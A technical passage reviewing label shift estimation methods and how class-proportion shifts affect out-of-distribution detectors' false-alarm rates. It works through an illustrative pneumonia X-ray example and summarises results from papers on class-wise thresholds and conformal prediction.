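2. The M-step averages the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate: q_{t+1}(y) = (1/m) Σ_i q_t(y | x_i).

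Suppose for simplicity that the X-ray network outputs a 64% probability of pneumonia for every film it labels as pneumonia and 2.3% for every film it labels as healthy, and that these probabilities match the source frequencies. In the 50/50 clinic, the average probability is 28.5%, which becomes the first new estimate of the proportion with pneumonia. Correcting the probabilities with that estimate and averaging again gives 41.2%. Repeating these steps gives 46.4%, then 48.5%, and the estimates converge to 50%.

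This is the same answer as BBSE gives, because a network with only two outputs carries no more information than the labels it predicts. In *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) used this connection to find out why maximum likelihood usually does better. They ran it with full calibrated probabilities and with probabilities derived only from the confusion matrix, simulating 100 datasets for each level of shift. The data were artificial data, MNIST and CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs. With the full probabilities, the mean squared error was 2 to 10 times lower than with BBSE, depending on the shift. With the probabilities from the confusion matrix, maximum likelihood did about as well as BBSE, so its advantage came from the extra detail in the full probabilities and not from the likelihood formula.

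### Why maximum likelihood needs calibration

Suppose the X-ray network makes the same predictions as before but is badly overconfident, assigning a 99% probability of pneumonia to every film it labels as pneumonia and 0.1% to every film it labels as healthy. EM then converges to 42.8%, barely above the raw count of 42.5%, because the probabilities are so extreme that adjusting them for new class proportions hardly changes them. Collecting more films wouldn't remove this error. BBSE would still give 50%, because it measures the network's mistakes directly.

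Garg and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood converges to the true weights if two conditions hold. First, the network must be calibrated for all classes jointly, meaning that among source inputs given the same list of class probabilities, each class occurs as often as predicted. Calibrating each class separately is not enough. Second, the confusion matrix built from the average probabilities must be invertible. If 10% of source films show pneumonia, a network that gives every film a 10% probability of pneumonia is calibrated on the source but fails the second condition, so its outputs could not be used to detect an outbreak.

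They also bound the error by the sum of two terms. The first is proportional to 1/√m, where m is the size of the target sample, and the second is proportional to the calibration error, which more target data doesn't reduce. Both terms grow when the network separates the classes poorly.

Deep networks are rarely well calibrated without adjustment, and Garg and colleagues report that uncalibrated maximum likelihood did worse than BBSE in earlier experiments. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration* first calibrates the network using temperature scaling with an added constant for each class. Maximum likelihood then outperformed both BBSE and RLLS across a range of datasets and shifts.

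### Updating the estimate one input at a time

Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, try to reduce the dependence on calibration. Their method, LEIP, uses only the most probable class for each input, so the exact probabilities matter less. It has three stages:

1. It accepts the network's labels for the most confident target inputs and counts them to get initial class proportions. The fraction it accepts equals the lowest recall of any class on the validation set, which would be 80% for the X-ray network.
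2. It takes the remaining inputs in order of decreasing confidence. For each one, it applies the Bayes correction with the current proportions, picks the most probable class and adds that label to the count.
3. It corrects every input again using the final proportions and counts the resulting labels.

Zhang and colleagues tested LEIP on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against EM, RLLS and plain counting. They trained a ResNet-18 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images and a small two-layer network on 10,000 MNIST images. They drew new class proportions at random from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how uneven the proportions tend to be. At α = 0.1, a few classes make up nearly all of the target data, while at α = 10 the classes are fairly balanced. Each result is an average over 50 draws.

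The table shows the mean squared error (×1,000) of the estimated weights for α = 0.1. The validation sets had 2,500 images for CIFAR-10 and 1,500 for MNIST. "Calibrated" means temperature scaling with per-class constants.

| Method | CIFAR-10, uncalibrated | CIFAR-10, calibrated | MNIST, uncalibrated | MNIST, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting predictions | 50.1 | – | 12.0 | – |
| RLLS | 5.27 | 4.66 | 2.62 | 2.60 |
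| EM | 14.06 | 3.16 | 2.99 | 0.30 |
| LEIP | 12.62 | 2.07 | 3.14 | 0.28 |

Calibration made much more difference than the choice between EM and LEIP. On MNIST, it cut EM's error to a tenth but hardly changed that of RLLS. Without calibration, RLLS was the best method on both datasets. LEIP's lead over EM was larger under milder shifts. At α = 1 on CIFAR-10 with calibration, LEIP's error was 0.57 and EM's was 1.23. But with plain temperature scaling on MNIST at α = 0.1, EM had the lower error, at 3.50 compared with 3.74 for LEIP.

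Another weakness of LEIP is that counting the most probable labels can give the wrong proportions even after a perfect correction. In the 50/50 clinic, a corrected network with recalls of 92% for pneumonia and 88% for healthy films would label 52% of films as pneumonia. This error is small when the network rarely misclassifies inputs, as on MNIST, but could be larger on difficult tasks. Zhang and colleagues assume a fairly accurate classifier.

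When the shift is slight, plain counting can estimate class proportions more accurately than methods that correct for bias. On MNIST with α = 10 and only 500 validation images, plain counting had an error of 0.60, while the three other methods had errors of at least 2.9, even after calibration. A small validation set gives noisy error rates and poor calibration, and here that noise added more error than the bias the methods were meant to remove.

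A more accurate estimate doesn't guarantee better classification either. When Zhang and colleagues used the estimated weights to correct the predictions, accuracy rose slightly at α = 0.1 and didn't change significantly under milder shifts. Average recall across classes fell significantly at α = 0.1. The corrected network predicted rare classes less often, so it avoided many false positives but missed more of the few real cases, which might be the ones that matter most to a hospital.

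### Adding a prior when there are many classes

With 1,000 classes, even a large target sample may contain only a handful of inputs from some of them, and the maximum likelihood estimate can be erratic. Maximum a posteriori label shift (MAPLS), proposed by Ye and co-authors, adds a prior belief about the class proportions. It uses a Dirichlet distribution, whose density is proportional to Π_y q(y)^(α_y − 1). The E-step stays the same and the M-step becomes:

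q_{t+1}(y) = [α_y − 1 + Σ_i q_t(y | x_i)] / Σ_k [α_k − 1 + Σ_i q_t(k | x_i)]

The prior acts like α_y − 1 extra examples of class y, so setting every α to 1 gives ordinary EM. Suppose the clinic has ten films and their corrected probabilities of pneumonia add up to 7. The ordinary M-step estimates the share of pneumonia as 70%. With α = 6 for both classes, the estimate becomes (7 + 5)/(10 + 10) = 60%. If there were 1,000 films and the probabilities added up to 700, the same prior would only lower the estimate to 69.8%.

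MAPLS uses the same α for every class, so its prior favours balanced proportions. FMAPLS, introduced in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu and Barria, 2025), gives each class its own α and updates these values along with the proportions. To save computation, it sets each α in proportion to the current estimate for its class. A prior chosen this way contains no outside information about the target, and it partly acts to keep each new estimate close to the last one.

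Hu and Barria trained networks on long-tailed versions of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, then tested the networks on data with a different long tail, in which the most common class had about 50 times as many images as the rarest. The table shows the KL divergence between the true and estimated proportions (lower is better) and the accuracy after correction, both averaged over 100 trials. For the CIFAR-100 results in the table, the most common class in the training set had about five times as many images as the rarest.

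| Method | CIFAR-100: KL | CIFAR-100: accuracy | ImageNet: KL | ImageNet: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 0.109 | 68.5% | 1.584 | 46.0% |
| BBSE | 0.069 | 68.3% | 0.351 | 50.9% |
| MAPLS | 0.069 | 68.2% | 0.229 | 51.2% |
| FMAPLS | 0.053 | 68.3% | 0.180 | 52.8% |

On ImageNet, both priors greatly improved on EM, though the comparison may be unfair to EM because Hu and Barria describe no calibration step. On CIFAR-100, FMAPLS halved the KL divergence without improving accuracy, so the extra precision was useful only for estimating the proportions themselves.

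BBSE became unstable when the training data were more uneven. With a 50-fold imbalance in the CIFAR-100 training set, its KL divergence rose to 2.264 and its accuracy fell to 45.1%, compared with 52.9% for EM. A network trained on very few images of a class may rarely predict that class, which makes the confusion matrix nearly non-invertible. RLLS did worse than BBSE on the sets in the table, with KL divergences of 0.606 and 0.967, although earlier studies had favoured it. Its penalty pulls the weights towards 1, but many of the true weights in these tests were far from 1.

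### Following proportions that keep changing

The methods so far treat the target as one batch with fixed proportions. In an outbreak, the share of pneumonia changes from day to day. Lipton and colleagues point out that when BBSE is applied to a window of recent inputs, a longer window reduces random error but includes older data.

Suppose the clinic takes 50 films a day and the share of pneumonia is rising by one percentage point a day. When the share is about 30%, an estimate from a two-day window has a standard error of about 6 points and lags the true share by a point or less. A 20-day window reduces the standard error to about 2 points but increases the lag to nearly 10. With a one-week window, the standard error and the lag are both about 3 points. The best length depends on how fast the proportions change, which the operator doesn't know in advance.

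An online method updates its estimate after each input. A single prediction gives a very poor estimate. By the BBSE formula, a film classified as pneumonia implies a pneumonia share of (1 − 0.05)/0.75 = 127%, and one classified as healthy implies −7%. But these values average out to the true share, so an algorithm can combine them over time.

According to Hu and Barria, Wu and co-authors were the first to study online label shift, in 2021. In their formulation, inputs arrive one after another, the class proportions may change at any step, and the learner never sees the true labels. They tested online gradient descent, which adjusts the classifier's class weights slightly after each input, and Follow the History, which averages all past estimates. That average becomes very stable over time, but it responds slowly to a late change, such as a disease outbreak.

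Later work added theoretical guarantees, usually bounds on regret, which is the extra loss compared with some ideal competitor. Baby and co-authors obtained optimal bounds against a competitor that can change at every step. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* compares its two-class method with an oracle that always knows the true proportions. The method estimates these proportions from its most confident predictions. Its regret after T inputs is at most on the order of √(T log T), so the average extra loss per input tends to zero. The guarantee requires the proportions to change smoothly, which they would not do in a sudden outbreak, and it limits how many inputs may lie near the decision boundary.

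Hu and Barria's online version of FMAPLS replaces the pass over the whole batch with a small update after each input. The computation for each update depends on the number of classes but not on the number of earlier inputs. A constant c sets the step size. A larger c makes the estimate more accurate but slower to respond. On the ImageNet test in the table, the online version had a KL divergence of 0.224 and an accuracy of 52.2%, close to the batch version's results.

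On CIFAR-100, the method needed about 1,500 to 2,000 inputs to converge, and on ImageNet it needed 10,000 to 11,000. At 50 images a day, even 1,500 inputs would take a month, though a problem with two classes should need fewer. Hu and Barria also kept the class proportions fixed within each stream, so their experiments did not test how well the method tracks proportions that change over time.

### When the inputs within a class change too

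All these methods assume that p(x | y) stays the same. Suppose the clinic installs a new scanner that raises the network's false-positive rate from 5% to 15%, while recall for pneumonia stays at 80% and the true share of pneumonia stays at 10%. The network now labels 21.5% of films as pneumonia. BBSE, still using the old error rates, estimates a share of (0.215 − 0.05)/0.75 = 22%. The Bayes correction would then wrongly multiply every patient's odds of pneumonia by about 2.5.

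Class proportions and the inputs within each class often change together. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) give the example of COVID-19 in *RLSbench*. During the pandemic, the share of positive cases changed along with treatments, patients' ages and the virus itself. They built a large benchmark for what they call relaxed label shift, in which class proportions can change freely and the inputs within each class change to a limited extent.

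The benchmark uses 14 datasets of images, text and tables, including tumour images from different hospitals and satellite photographs from different years. Garg and colleagues formed 56 pairs of source and target data, then varied the class proportions in the target data to get 560 pairs. They trained more than 30,000 models and tested both ordinary training on the source data and domain adaptation methods, which use unlabelled target data to adapt a model to the target.

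Most of these methods helped when the source and target had similar class proportions, but under severe shifts most did worse than ordinary training on the source. Garg and colleagues added two corrections. During training, they balanced the classes in both datasets, using the model's own predictions as labels for the target. After training, they estimated the target proportions, with RLLS by default, and applied the Bayes correction. Together, these often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points under large shifts and changed it by less than 0.5 points when the proportions hadn't shifted.

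Estimates of class proportions can therefore be useful even when the label shift assumption is only roughly true. But the benefit varied, and for three of the adaptation methods, the final correction slightly reduced accuracy on images when the proportions had changed little. On image and tabular data, models adapted to the target generally estimated the proportions better than models trained only on the source, probably because adaptation had reduced the effect of the other changes. On text, the source-only models were about as good or slightly better.

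Garg and colleagues also compared RLLS and maximum likelihood with a simple average of the network's probabilities. Which of the three did best depended on the severity of the shift, probably because averaging gives an estimate close to the source proportions, which is a good guess when they have changed little. The theoretical guarantees for RLLS and maximum likelihood require p(x | y) to stay the same, and Garg and colleagues leave open how the two methods' errors behave when it changes.

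If the inputs within each class can change without limit, unlabelled data can't determine the new class proportions. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows this for a related quantity, the distribution of a classifier's scores within each class. Source labels and unlabelled target inputs aren't enough to determine that distribution, but it can be estimated from a labelled target sample. The number of labels needed per class grows as log K/ε², where K is the number of classes and ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times as many labels.

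Estimating class proportions alone can take few labels when there are only two classes. If doctors diagnose 200 randomly chosen patients in the 50/50 clinic, the estimated share with pneumonia has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. BBSE has a similar error, 3.4 points, with 1,000 unlabelled films and 1,000 source films. The estimate from diagnosed patients also remains valid if the clinic has changed its scanner.

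## Why does label shift change a detector's false-alarm rate, and do separate thresholds for each class prevent it?

A detector's overall false-alarm rate is the average of its rates for the known classes, weighted by how common each class is. If the detector flags inputs from some classes more often than others, label shift changes the overall rate, even though the detector and the inputs within each class stay the same.

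Suppose the X-ray detector flags 3% of healthy films and 23% of pneumonia films. Among 1,000 source films, 900 healthy and 100 with pneumonia, it raises 27 + 23 = 50 false alarms, a rate of 5%. Among 1,000 films from the 50/50 outbreak, it raises 15 + 115 = 130, a rate of 13%.

### The false-alarm rate as a weighted average

Write a(y) for the share of class y that the detector flags:

a(y) = P(S(x) ≥ τ | y)

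Like a classifier's recall, a(y) stays constant under label shift, as long as the threshold τ does. The overall false-alarm rate in the target is:

A(q) = Σ_y q(y) a(y)

Subtracting the source rate gives the effect of the shift:

A(q) − A(p) = Σ_y [q(y) − p(y)] a(y)

With two classes, the change in the overall false-alarm rate is the change in the share of pneumonia multiplied by the gap between the two class rates. In the example, that is 0.4 × 20 = 8 percentage points. The overall rate lies between the lowest and the highest class rate, and it stays constant under every shift only if all the class rates are equal. Class rates are seldom equal, partly because classes with few training examples often score as less familiar.

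With a fixed threshold, label shift among the known classes can change the false-alarm rate but not the rate of missed detections, because the OOD inputs haven't changed. A simulation in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) shows the same pattern for a general change in the ID scores, moving a bell curve of ID scores slightly closer to the OOD scores. At the threshold that accepts 5% of OOD inputs, the share of ID inputs accepted falls from about 84% to 80%, while the OOD share stays at 5%.

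A flagged input nevertheless becomes less likely to be OOD. In the earlier clinic, 20 of 1,000 films show an unseen disease and the detector catches 7 of them. Before the outbreak it also raises 49 false alarms, so one flagged film in eight shows the new disease. In the 50/50 outbreak it raises 127 false alarms, so only one in 19 does. The hospital could raise the threshold until the detector again flags only 5% of known films, but it would then miss more of the unseen disease. FPR95 therefore also depends on the class proportions, since its threshold must accept 95% of the test set's ID inputs, whatever their class mix.

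AUROC is another weighted average. It compares a random OOD input with a random ID input, and the ID input comes from class y with probability q(y), so:

AUROC(q) = Σ_y q(y) AUROC_y

AUROC_y is the chance that a random OOD input scores as more unfamiliar than a random input from class y. If AUROC_y is 0.92 for healthy films and 0.72 for pneumonia films, the detector has an AUROC of 0.90 on the source and 0.82 in the 50/50 clinic. A published AUROC therefore describes a detector on one mix of known classes, often a balanced one.

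### How much the class rates differ

Guarrera and colleagues measured these differences in seven pretrained image classifiers. The classifiers covered CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and GTSRB (German traffic signs), and they used three network designs: AlexNet, DenseNet and WideResNet. Besides maximum softmax, maximum logit and energy, the study included four other detectors:

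- A k-nearest-neighbour detector measures how far an input's outputs lie from those of training images.
- A one-class support vector machine (SVM) learns a boundary around the training data.
- The Mahalanobis detector measures the distance from an input's features to the average features of a class, adjusted for how much the features normally vary.
- ODIN rescales the softmax and slightly alters each image before scoring it.

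With one threshold that accepted 95% of all ID images, the acceptance rate varied widely between classes. For maximum logit on ImageNet, it ranged from 72.9% to 100%, so the false-alarm rate was 27.1% for one class and zero for others. The one-class SVM accepted 0.8% of the images in one traffic-sign class and every image in another. Guarrera and colleagues grouped images by predicted class, so these figures only approximate the rates a(y) for the true classes.

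They then simulated label shift on CIFAR-10 with 100,000 random pairs of class proportions, one for the training data and one for the test data. The false-alarm rate moved further from 5% as the two sets of proportions became more different, with deviations of about one percentage point.

The weighted average predicts an effect of about this size. If all possible mixes of K classes are equally likely, the standard deviation of the overall false-alarm rate equals the standard deviation of the class rates divided by √(K + 1). For CIFAR-10, the class rates had a standard deviation of 1.89 points, so the formula gives about 0.6 points for one random mix and 0.8 points for the difference between two. For ImageNet, it gives only 0.15 points, because random increases and decreases across 1,000 classes largely cancel out. Random mixes are therefore a mild test. In an outbreak, the share of one class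 rises, and the overall rate moves towards that class's rate.

### Flooding a detector with false alarms

Guarrera and colleagues warn that an attacker could deliberately send many inputs from classes with high false-alarm rates, and that the resulting false alarms would eventually make the system less sensitive to real OOD inputs. They did not test such an attack, but increasing the share of inputs from those classes would raise the overall false-alarm rate.

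Suppose doctors have time to review 60 flagged films. On a normal batch of 1,000, the detector flags 56 and they review all of them, including the 7 that show the unseen disease. An attacker then submits 1,000 ordinary pneumonia films, which add 230 false alarms. The doctors can now review about a fifth of the 286 flagged films, so they would expect to see only one or two of the 7. If the hospital responds by raising the threshold, some of the 7 will no longer be flagged.

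The attacker doesn't need to alter any images, so a filter for tampered inputs would not help. If the attacker can see which films the detector flags, they could find the best class to send by sending a few films from each class and counting the flags.

Equal false-alarm rates for every class would limit this attack, since 1,000 extra films would add about 50 false alarms whatever their class. But they wouldn't stop an attacker who keeps resubmitting a few films the detector has already flagged. Resubmitting films changes the distribution of inputs within the class, so it isn't only label shift.

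### A threshold for each predicted class

Guarrera and colleagues propose replacing the single threshold τ with one threshold for each class. The network first predicts a class ŷ, and the detector then flags the input if:

S(x) ≥ τ_ŷ

The threshold τ_j is the value that accepts 95% of the ID images that the network assigns to class j. In the X-ray example, the hospital would lower the threshold for films the network labels healthy and raise it for films it labels pneumonia. The method works with any of the scores above and doesn't require retraining.

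The table shows the results for maximum logit. Missed detections are averaged over the OOD datasets used with each classifier, for example 19 datasets for the CIFAR-10 WideResNet and 8 for ImageNet.

| Classifier | Accepted per class, one threshold | Accepted per class, class thresholds | OOD missed, one threshold | OOD missed, class thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 91.2–97.5% | 94.9–95.0% | 39% | 42% |
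| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 88.9–98.3% | 94.9–95.0% | 39% | 39% |
| SVHN, WideResNet | 91.0–96.7% | 94.9–95.0% | 8% | 8% |
| GTSRB, AlexNet | 75.9–100% | 93.3–95.0% | 33% | 35% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 83.8–100% | 93.9–95.0% | 73% | 71% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 82.5–100% | 93.8–95.0% | 72% | 69% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 72.9–100% | 90.0–94.9% | 57% | 65% |

Guarrera and colleagues consider the increase in missed detections from class thresholds well worth accepting, but they base this on the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, where the increase was 3 points. On ImageNet, class thresholds reduced the share of OOD images detected from 43% to 35%, a loss of almost a fifth. On CIFAR-100, they slightly improved detection. Results for the other detectors were also mixed. On traffic signs, missed detections rose from 49% to 61% for the k-nearest-neighbour detector and fell from 83% to 66% for the one-class SVM.

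The cost varies because it depends on which classes the network assigns the OOD inputs to. If r(j) is the share of OOD inputs that it labels as class j, and m_j is the share of those that the detector accepts, then:

missed detections = Σ_j r(j) m_j

Suppose the class thresholds lower the miss rate m from 70% to 60% for new-disease films labelled healthy and raise it from 50% to 80% for those labelled pneumonia. If the network labels seven in eight films of the new disease as pneumonia, the overall miss rate rises from 52.5% to 77.5%. If it labels seven in eight as healthy, the overall rate falls from 67.5% to 62.5%. The hospital can't know in advance what share of these films, r(j), will get each label, and the split can be very uneven. When Guarrera and colleagues gave images of house numbers to a network trained on CIFAR-100, it assigned most of them to a single class.

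They also tested how a slightly wrong single threshold affects missed detections, since the threshold might be wrong when the validation set has a different class mix from the target. They shifted it at random by up to half the distance to the most extreme class threshold, and it often did worse than the class thresholds. But they didn't shift the class thresholds, so the comparison doesn't show which approach is more sensitive to error.

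### Testing the thresholds on new images

The acceptance rates in the table vary too little between classes for the thresholds to have been tested on new data. The CIFAR-10 test set has about 1,000 images per class. If the thresholds came from another 1,000 images per class, chance would make the acceptance rates vary with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. The reported standard deviation is 0.03 points, so Guarrera and colleagues evidently set and tested the class thresholds on the same images. The results therefore show only that the thresholds equalise the rates on the images used to set them, which is true by construction.

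A rough calculation suggests how much the acceptance rate would vary on new images. An acceptance rate of 95% measured on n images has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05 / n), and setting the threshold on another n images adds an error of about the same size. The table compares the resulting spread with the spread Guarrera and colleagues measured for a single threshold with maximum logit.

| Dataset | Test images per class | Spread with one threshold (measured) | Spread with class thresholds on new images (calculated) |
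|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 1,000 | 1.9 points | 1.0 point |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 100 | 3.0 points | 3.1 points |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 50 | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

Separate thresholds would roughly halve the spread with 1,000 images per class, but with 100 or fewer, random error in the thresholds would cancel most or all of the benefit. Guarrera and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to set a meaningful threshold for a class with very few examples, and leave the problem to future work.

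Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026) did use separate test data in *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*, a more recent study of microscope slides of mouse liver. Their network labels each pixel as healthy tissue or one of several known kinds of lesion. A Mahalanobis detector then flags pixels that look unfamiliar. The OOD test data contained dying cells and flaws from staining or processing, neither of which the network had seen in training.

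| Result on the test slides | One threshold | Threshold per predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy tissue flagged as OOD | 0.07% | 0.09% |
| Known lesions flagged as OOD | 28.08% | 3.64% |
| OOD pixels accepted as a known lesion | 0.69% | 10.51% |
| OOD pixels accepted as healthy | 0.30% | 0.11% |

With one threshold, the detector flagged known lesions about 400 times as often as healthy tissue. If lesions increased from 1% to 10% of the tissue, the overall false-alarm rate would rise from about 0.35% to 2.9%. With a separate threshold for each class, the rate would rise from about 0.13% to 0.45%. Graf and colleagues did not simulate label shift, but their results imply that separate thresholds would greatly reduce its effect here.

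Some of the improvement may come from looser thresholds rather than from setting one for each class. The single threshold accepted 98.6% of the pixels used to set it, while the class thresholds accepted 99.6% of the pixels in each predicted class. Graf and colleagues chose both levels by the same rule on validation data, but a looser level by itself lowers false alarms and increases missed detections.

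The effect of class thresholds also depended on the type of score. With maximum logit, a single threshold already treated the classes fairly evenly, so there was little to correct. Class thresholds slightly increased the share of known lesions flagged, from 2.1% to 2.8%, and reduced the share of OOD pixels accepted from 46.6% to 40.7%.

The class thresholds also produced more false alarms than intended. They were meant to flag 0.4% of the pixels in each predicted class, but the detector flagged 3.64% of known lesions on the test slides. One likely reason is that Graf and colleagues set the thresholds on training and validation images together, and a network's features usually fit its training images better than new ones.

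### Why predicted classes give only approximate protection

Even with unlimited data, thresholds for predicted classes wouldn't fully protect a detector against label shift. The films that a network labels as pneumonia include some healthy ones, and the proportion of these changes when the class proportions change. The false-alarm rate among inputs predicted as class j is:

P(flag | ŷ = j) = Σ_y q(y | ŷ = j) · P(S(x) ≥ τ_j | y, ŷ = j)

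Label shift changes the first factor but not the second. Misclassified inputs also tend to look less familiar than correctly classified ones, so the detector usually flags them more often.

The table gives invented flagging rates for the X-ray network after the hospital has set a threshold for each predicted class.

| True class | Predicted class | Share flagged | Films in source | False alarms | Films in 50/50 clinic | False alarms |
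|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Healthy | 4.5% | 855 | 38.5 | 475 | 21.4 |
| Pneumonia | Healthy | 25% | 20 | 5.0 | 100 | 25.0 |
| Healthy | Pneumonia | 10% | 45 | 4.5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Pneumonia | Pneumonia | 2% | 80 | 1.6 | 400 | 8.0 |

In the source data, the false-alarm rate is about 5% for both predicted classes. In the outbreak, it falls from 4.9% to 2.5% among films predicted to show pneumonia, because a larger share of them actually do. It rises from 5.0% to 8.1% among films predicted to be healthy, because more of them are missed pneumonia cases.

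With separate thresholds, the overall false-alarm rate rises only from 5.0% to 5.7%, whereas it reaches 13% with a single threshold. The rise is small because the detector flags 4.8% of all healthy films and 6.6% of all pneumonia films, a gap of less than 2 points, compared with 20 points for the single threshold. Label shift would not change the overall rate at all if the network made no mistakes, or if the detector flagged correct and incorrect predictions equally often. Separate thresholds protect least when a network makes many errors and the detector flags most of them.

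### Guarantees for each true class

Conformal prediction, a statistical method that outputs a set of plausible classes for each input, can limit the false-alarm rate for each true class. It needs a score s_k(x) for how unlike class k an input looks. For each class, it compares the new input with n_k held-out examples that really belong to that class:

p_k(x) = (1 + number of class-k examples that score at least s_k(x)) / (n_k + 1)

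The set C(x) contains every class with p_k(x) above a chosen level α, such as 5%. If the set is empty, the input resembles none of the known classes and the detector flags it.

Suppose the hospital holds out 900 healthy films and 100 pneumonia films. A new film looks less like pneumonia than 97 of the 100 pneumonia films, so its value for pneumonia is (1 + 3)/101, or 4.0%. It looks less like a healthy film than 890 of the 900 healthy films, so its value for healthy is (1 + 10)/901, or 1.2%. Both values are below 5%, so the detector flags the film.

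If a new film does show pneumonia, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 101 pneumonia films. The chance that it ranks among the strangest 5% is therefore at most 5%, however good or bad the score is. The detector flags a film only if it has excluded every class, including the correct one, so the false-alarm rate for each class is at most α. The overall rate is:

Σ_k q(k) P(C(x) is empty | y = k) ≤ Σ_k q(k) α = α

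This bound holds for any class proportions, but it requires labelled examples of each class and an unchanged p(x | y), a condition that *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* calls within-class exchangeability. Unlike thresholds for predicted classes, the bound accounts for misclassified inputs, because the held-out pneumonia films include those that the network labels healthy.

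The guarantee is an average over possible sets of held-out films. With 100 held-out pneumonia films, the hospital's false-alarm rate for pneumonia could easily be 3% or 7%, because its standard deviation is about 2 points. The bound also doesn't limit missed detections, so a poor score would satisfy it and still let most OOD inputs through.

Basic conformal prediction uses one threshold for all classes, so it has the same weakness as a single detection threshold. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested it on photographs of seven skin conditions. Its prediction sets included the correct class at the chosen rate overall, but too often for harmless moles and too rarely for the other conditions, including melanoma. In a second experiment, on tissue slides from breast cancer patients, the researchers resampled the test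 set to change its class proportions, and the overall guarantee failed.

Like recall, guarantees for each class can fail if the mix of subtypes within a class changes, for example if viral pneumonia becomes more common than bacterial. Calibrating the two subtypes separately would solve this, but the hospital would need to know the subtype of each held-out film.

### BCOPS: using unlabelled target data

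A conformal detector's power to catch OOD inputs depends on its score. Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, designed one for a target that has both label shift and a new class. Their method, balanced and conformal optimized prediction sets (BCOPS), assumes that the density of target inputs is:

q(x) = Σ_k π_k p(x | k) + ε e(x)

Here π_k is the new share of known class k, ε is the share of outliers and e(x) is their density. This is open-set label shift, with a known share ρ of 1 − ε. BCOPS needs a batch of unlabelled target inputs. For each known class, it works as follows:

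1. It splits the labelled source data and the unlabelled target data into two halves.
2. On one half, it trains a two-way classifier to distinguish the source examples of class k from the target inputs. The output estimates v_k(x) = p(x | k) / [p(x | k) + q(x)].
3. For each target input in the other half, it compares v_k(x) with the values for the source examples of class k in that half. It removes class k from the set if the input's value is among the lowest 5%.
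4. It then swaps the halves, so that every target input gets a set.

The target data help because a new disease makes some kinds of film much more common than they would be under any mix of the known classes. Suppose a pattern appears in 0.1% of healthy films, 0.2% of pneumonia films and half of the films showing the new disease. If 90% of target films are healthy and 10% show pneumonia, about 0.11% have the pattern. If the new disease then makes up 10% of the films and healthy ones fall to 80%, about 5% have it. The pattern is then about 50 times as common in the target as among healthy films, and 25 times as common as among pneumonia films. For films with the pattern, v_k is therefore low for both known classes, and BCOPS is likely to flag these films.

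Guan and Tibshirani compared BCOPS with two alternatives on simulated data with ten features. The training data had 500 examples from each of two classes, and the test data had 500 from each class plus 500 outliers. One alternative scored inputs by their density within each class. The other compared each class with the source data as a whole, as an ordinary classifier does. All three used conformal calibration with α = 5%.

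| Method | Outliers flagged | Known inputs given only the correct class | Correct class included (class 1, class 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density within each class | 46% | 57% | 96%, 97% |
| Comparison with source data | 20% | 94% | 94%, 95% |
| BCOPS | 84% | 95% | 96%, 97% |

All three methods included the correct class about as often as intended, as the theory predicts, but BCOPS caught far more outliers. On MNIST, where the training data contained the digits 0 to 5 and the test data all ten, BCOPS handled the unseen digits best but was slightly worse at classifying the known ones than the comparison method that used source data. BCOPS also needs a batch of test inputs to learn from, which a clinic that must assess each film as it arrives does not have. Even with a batch, if only a few films show a new disease, they barely change q(x).

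BCOPS also relies on accurate labels. In *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations*, Barreto de Farias and de Castro (2025) randomly replaced a growing share of the training labels in two simulated datasets and MNIST. The prediction sets still included the correct class about as often as intended, except at high noise levels in the two-class simulation. But the share of outliers flagged dropped markedly in all three experiments as noise rose from 0 to 10%.

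A likely reason is that the mislabelled examples loosen the threshold. If 5% of the films labelled pneumonia really show healthy lungs, those films may have the lowest values of v_k in that class. The threshold at the lowest 5% then falls among the healthy films, so to be accepted, an outlier only has to resemble pneumonia about as much as a healthy film does. A hospital that checked only how often its sets included the correct class would miss the problem.

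### Classes with few examples

Calibrating each class separately is difficult when some classes are rare. With n_k held-out examples of class k, the smallest possible value of p_k(x) is 1/(n_k + 1). If a class has fewer than 19 held-out examples, p_k(x) can never fall to 5%, so the class's conformal threshold is effectively infinite.

One such class is enough to disable an OOD detector. Suppose the hospital adds tuberculosis as a third class but has only 12 films to hold out. The smallest possible value is 1/13, or 7.7%, which is above α, so every set contains tuberculosis. The detector flags only films with empty sets, so it never flags anything. The hospital could use α = 8% for tuberculosis, but the detector would then flag a film only if it looked less like tuberculosis than all 12 examples. Setting thresholds by predicted class limits the damage, because an unreliable tuberculosis threshold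 then affects only the films that the network labels as tuberculosis.

*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) shows how severe this problem can be on Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of photographs of 1,081 plant species. The goal was for the prediction sets to include the correct species 90% of the time.

| Method | Average number of species in the set | Species included less than half the time when correct |
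|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 1.57 | 421 |
| Threshold for each species | 780 | 0 |
| One threshold, score adjusted for class shares | 2.57 | 180 |

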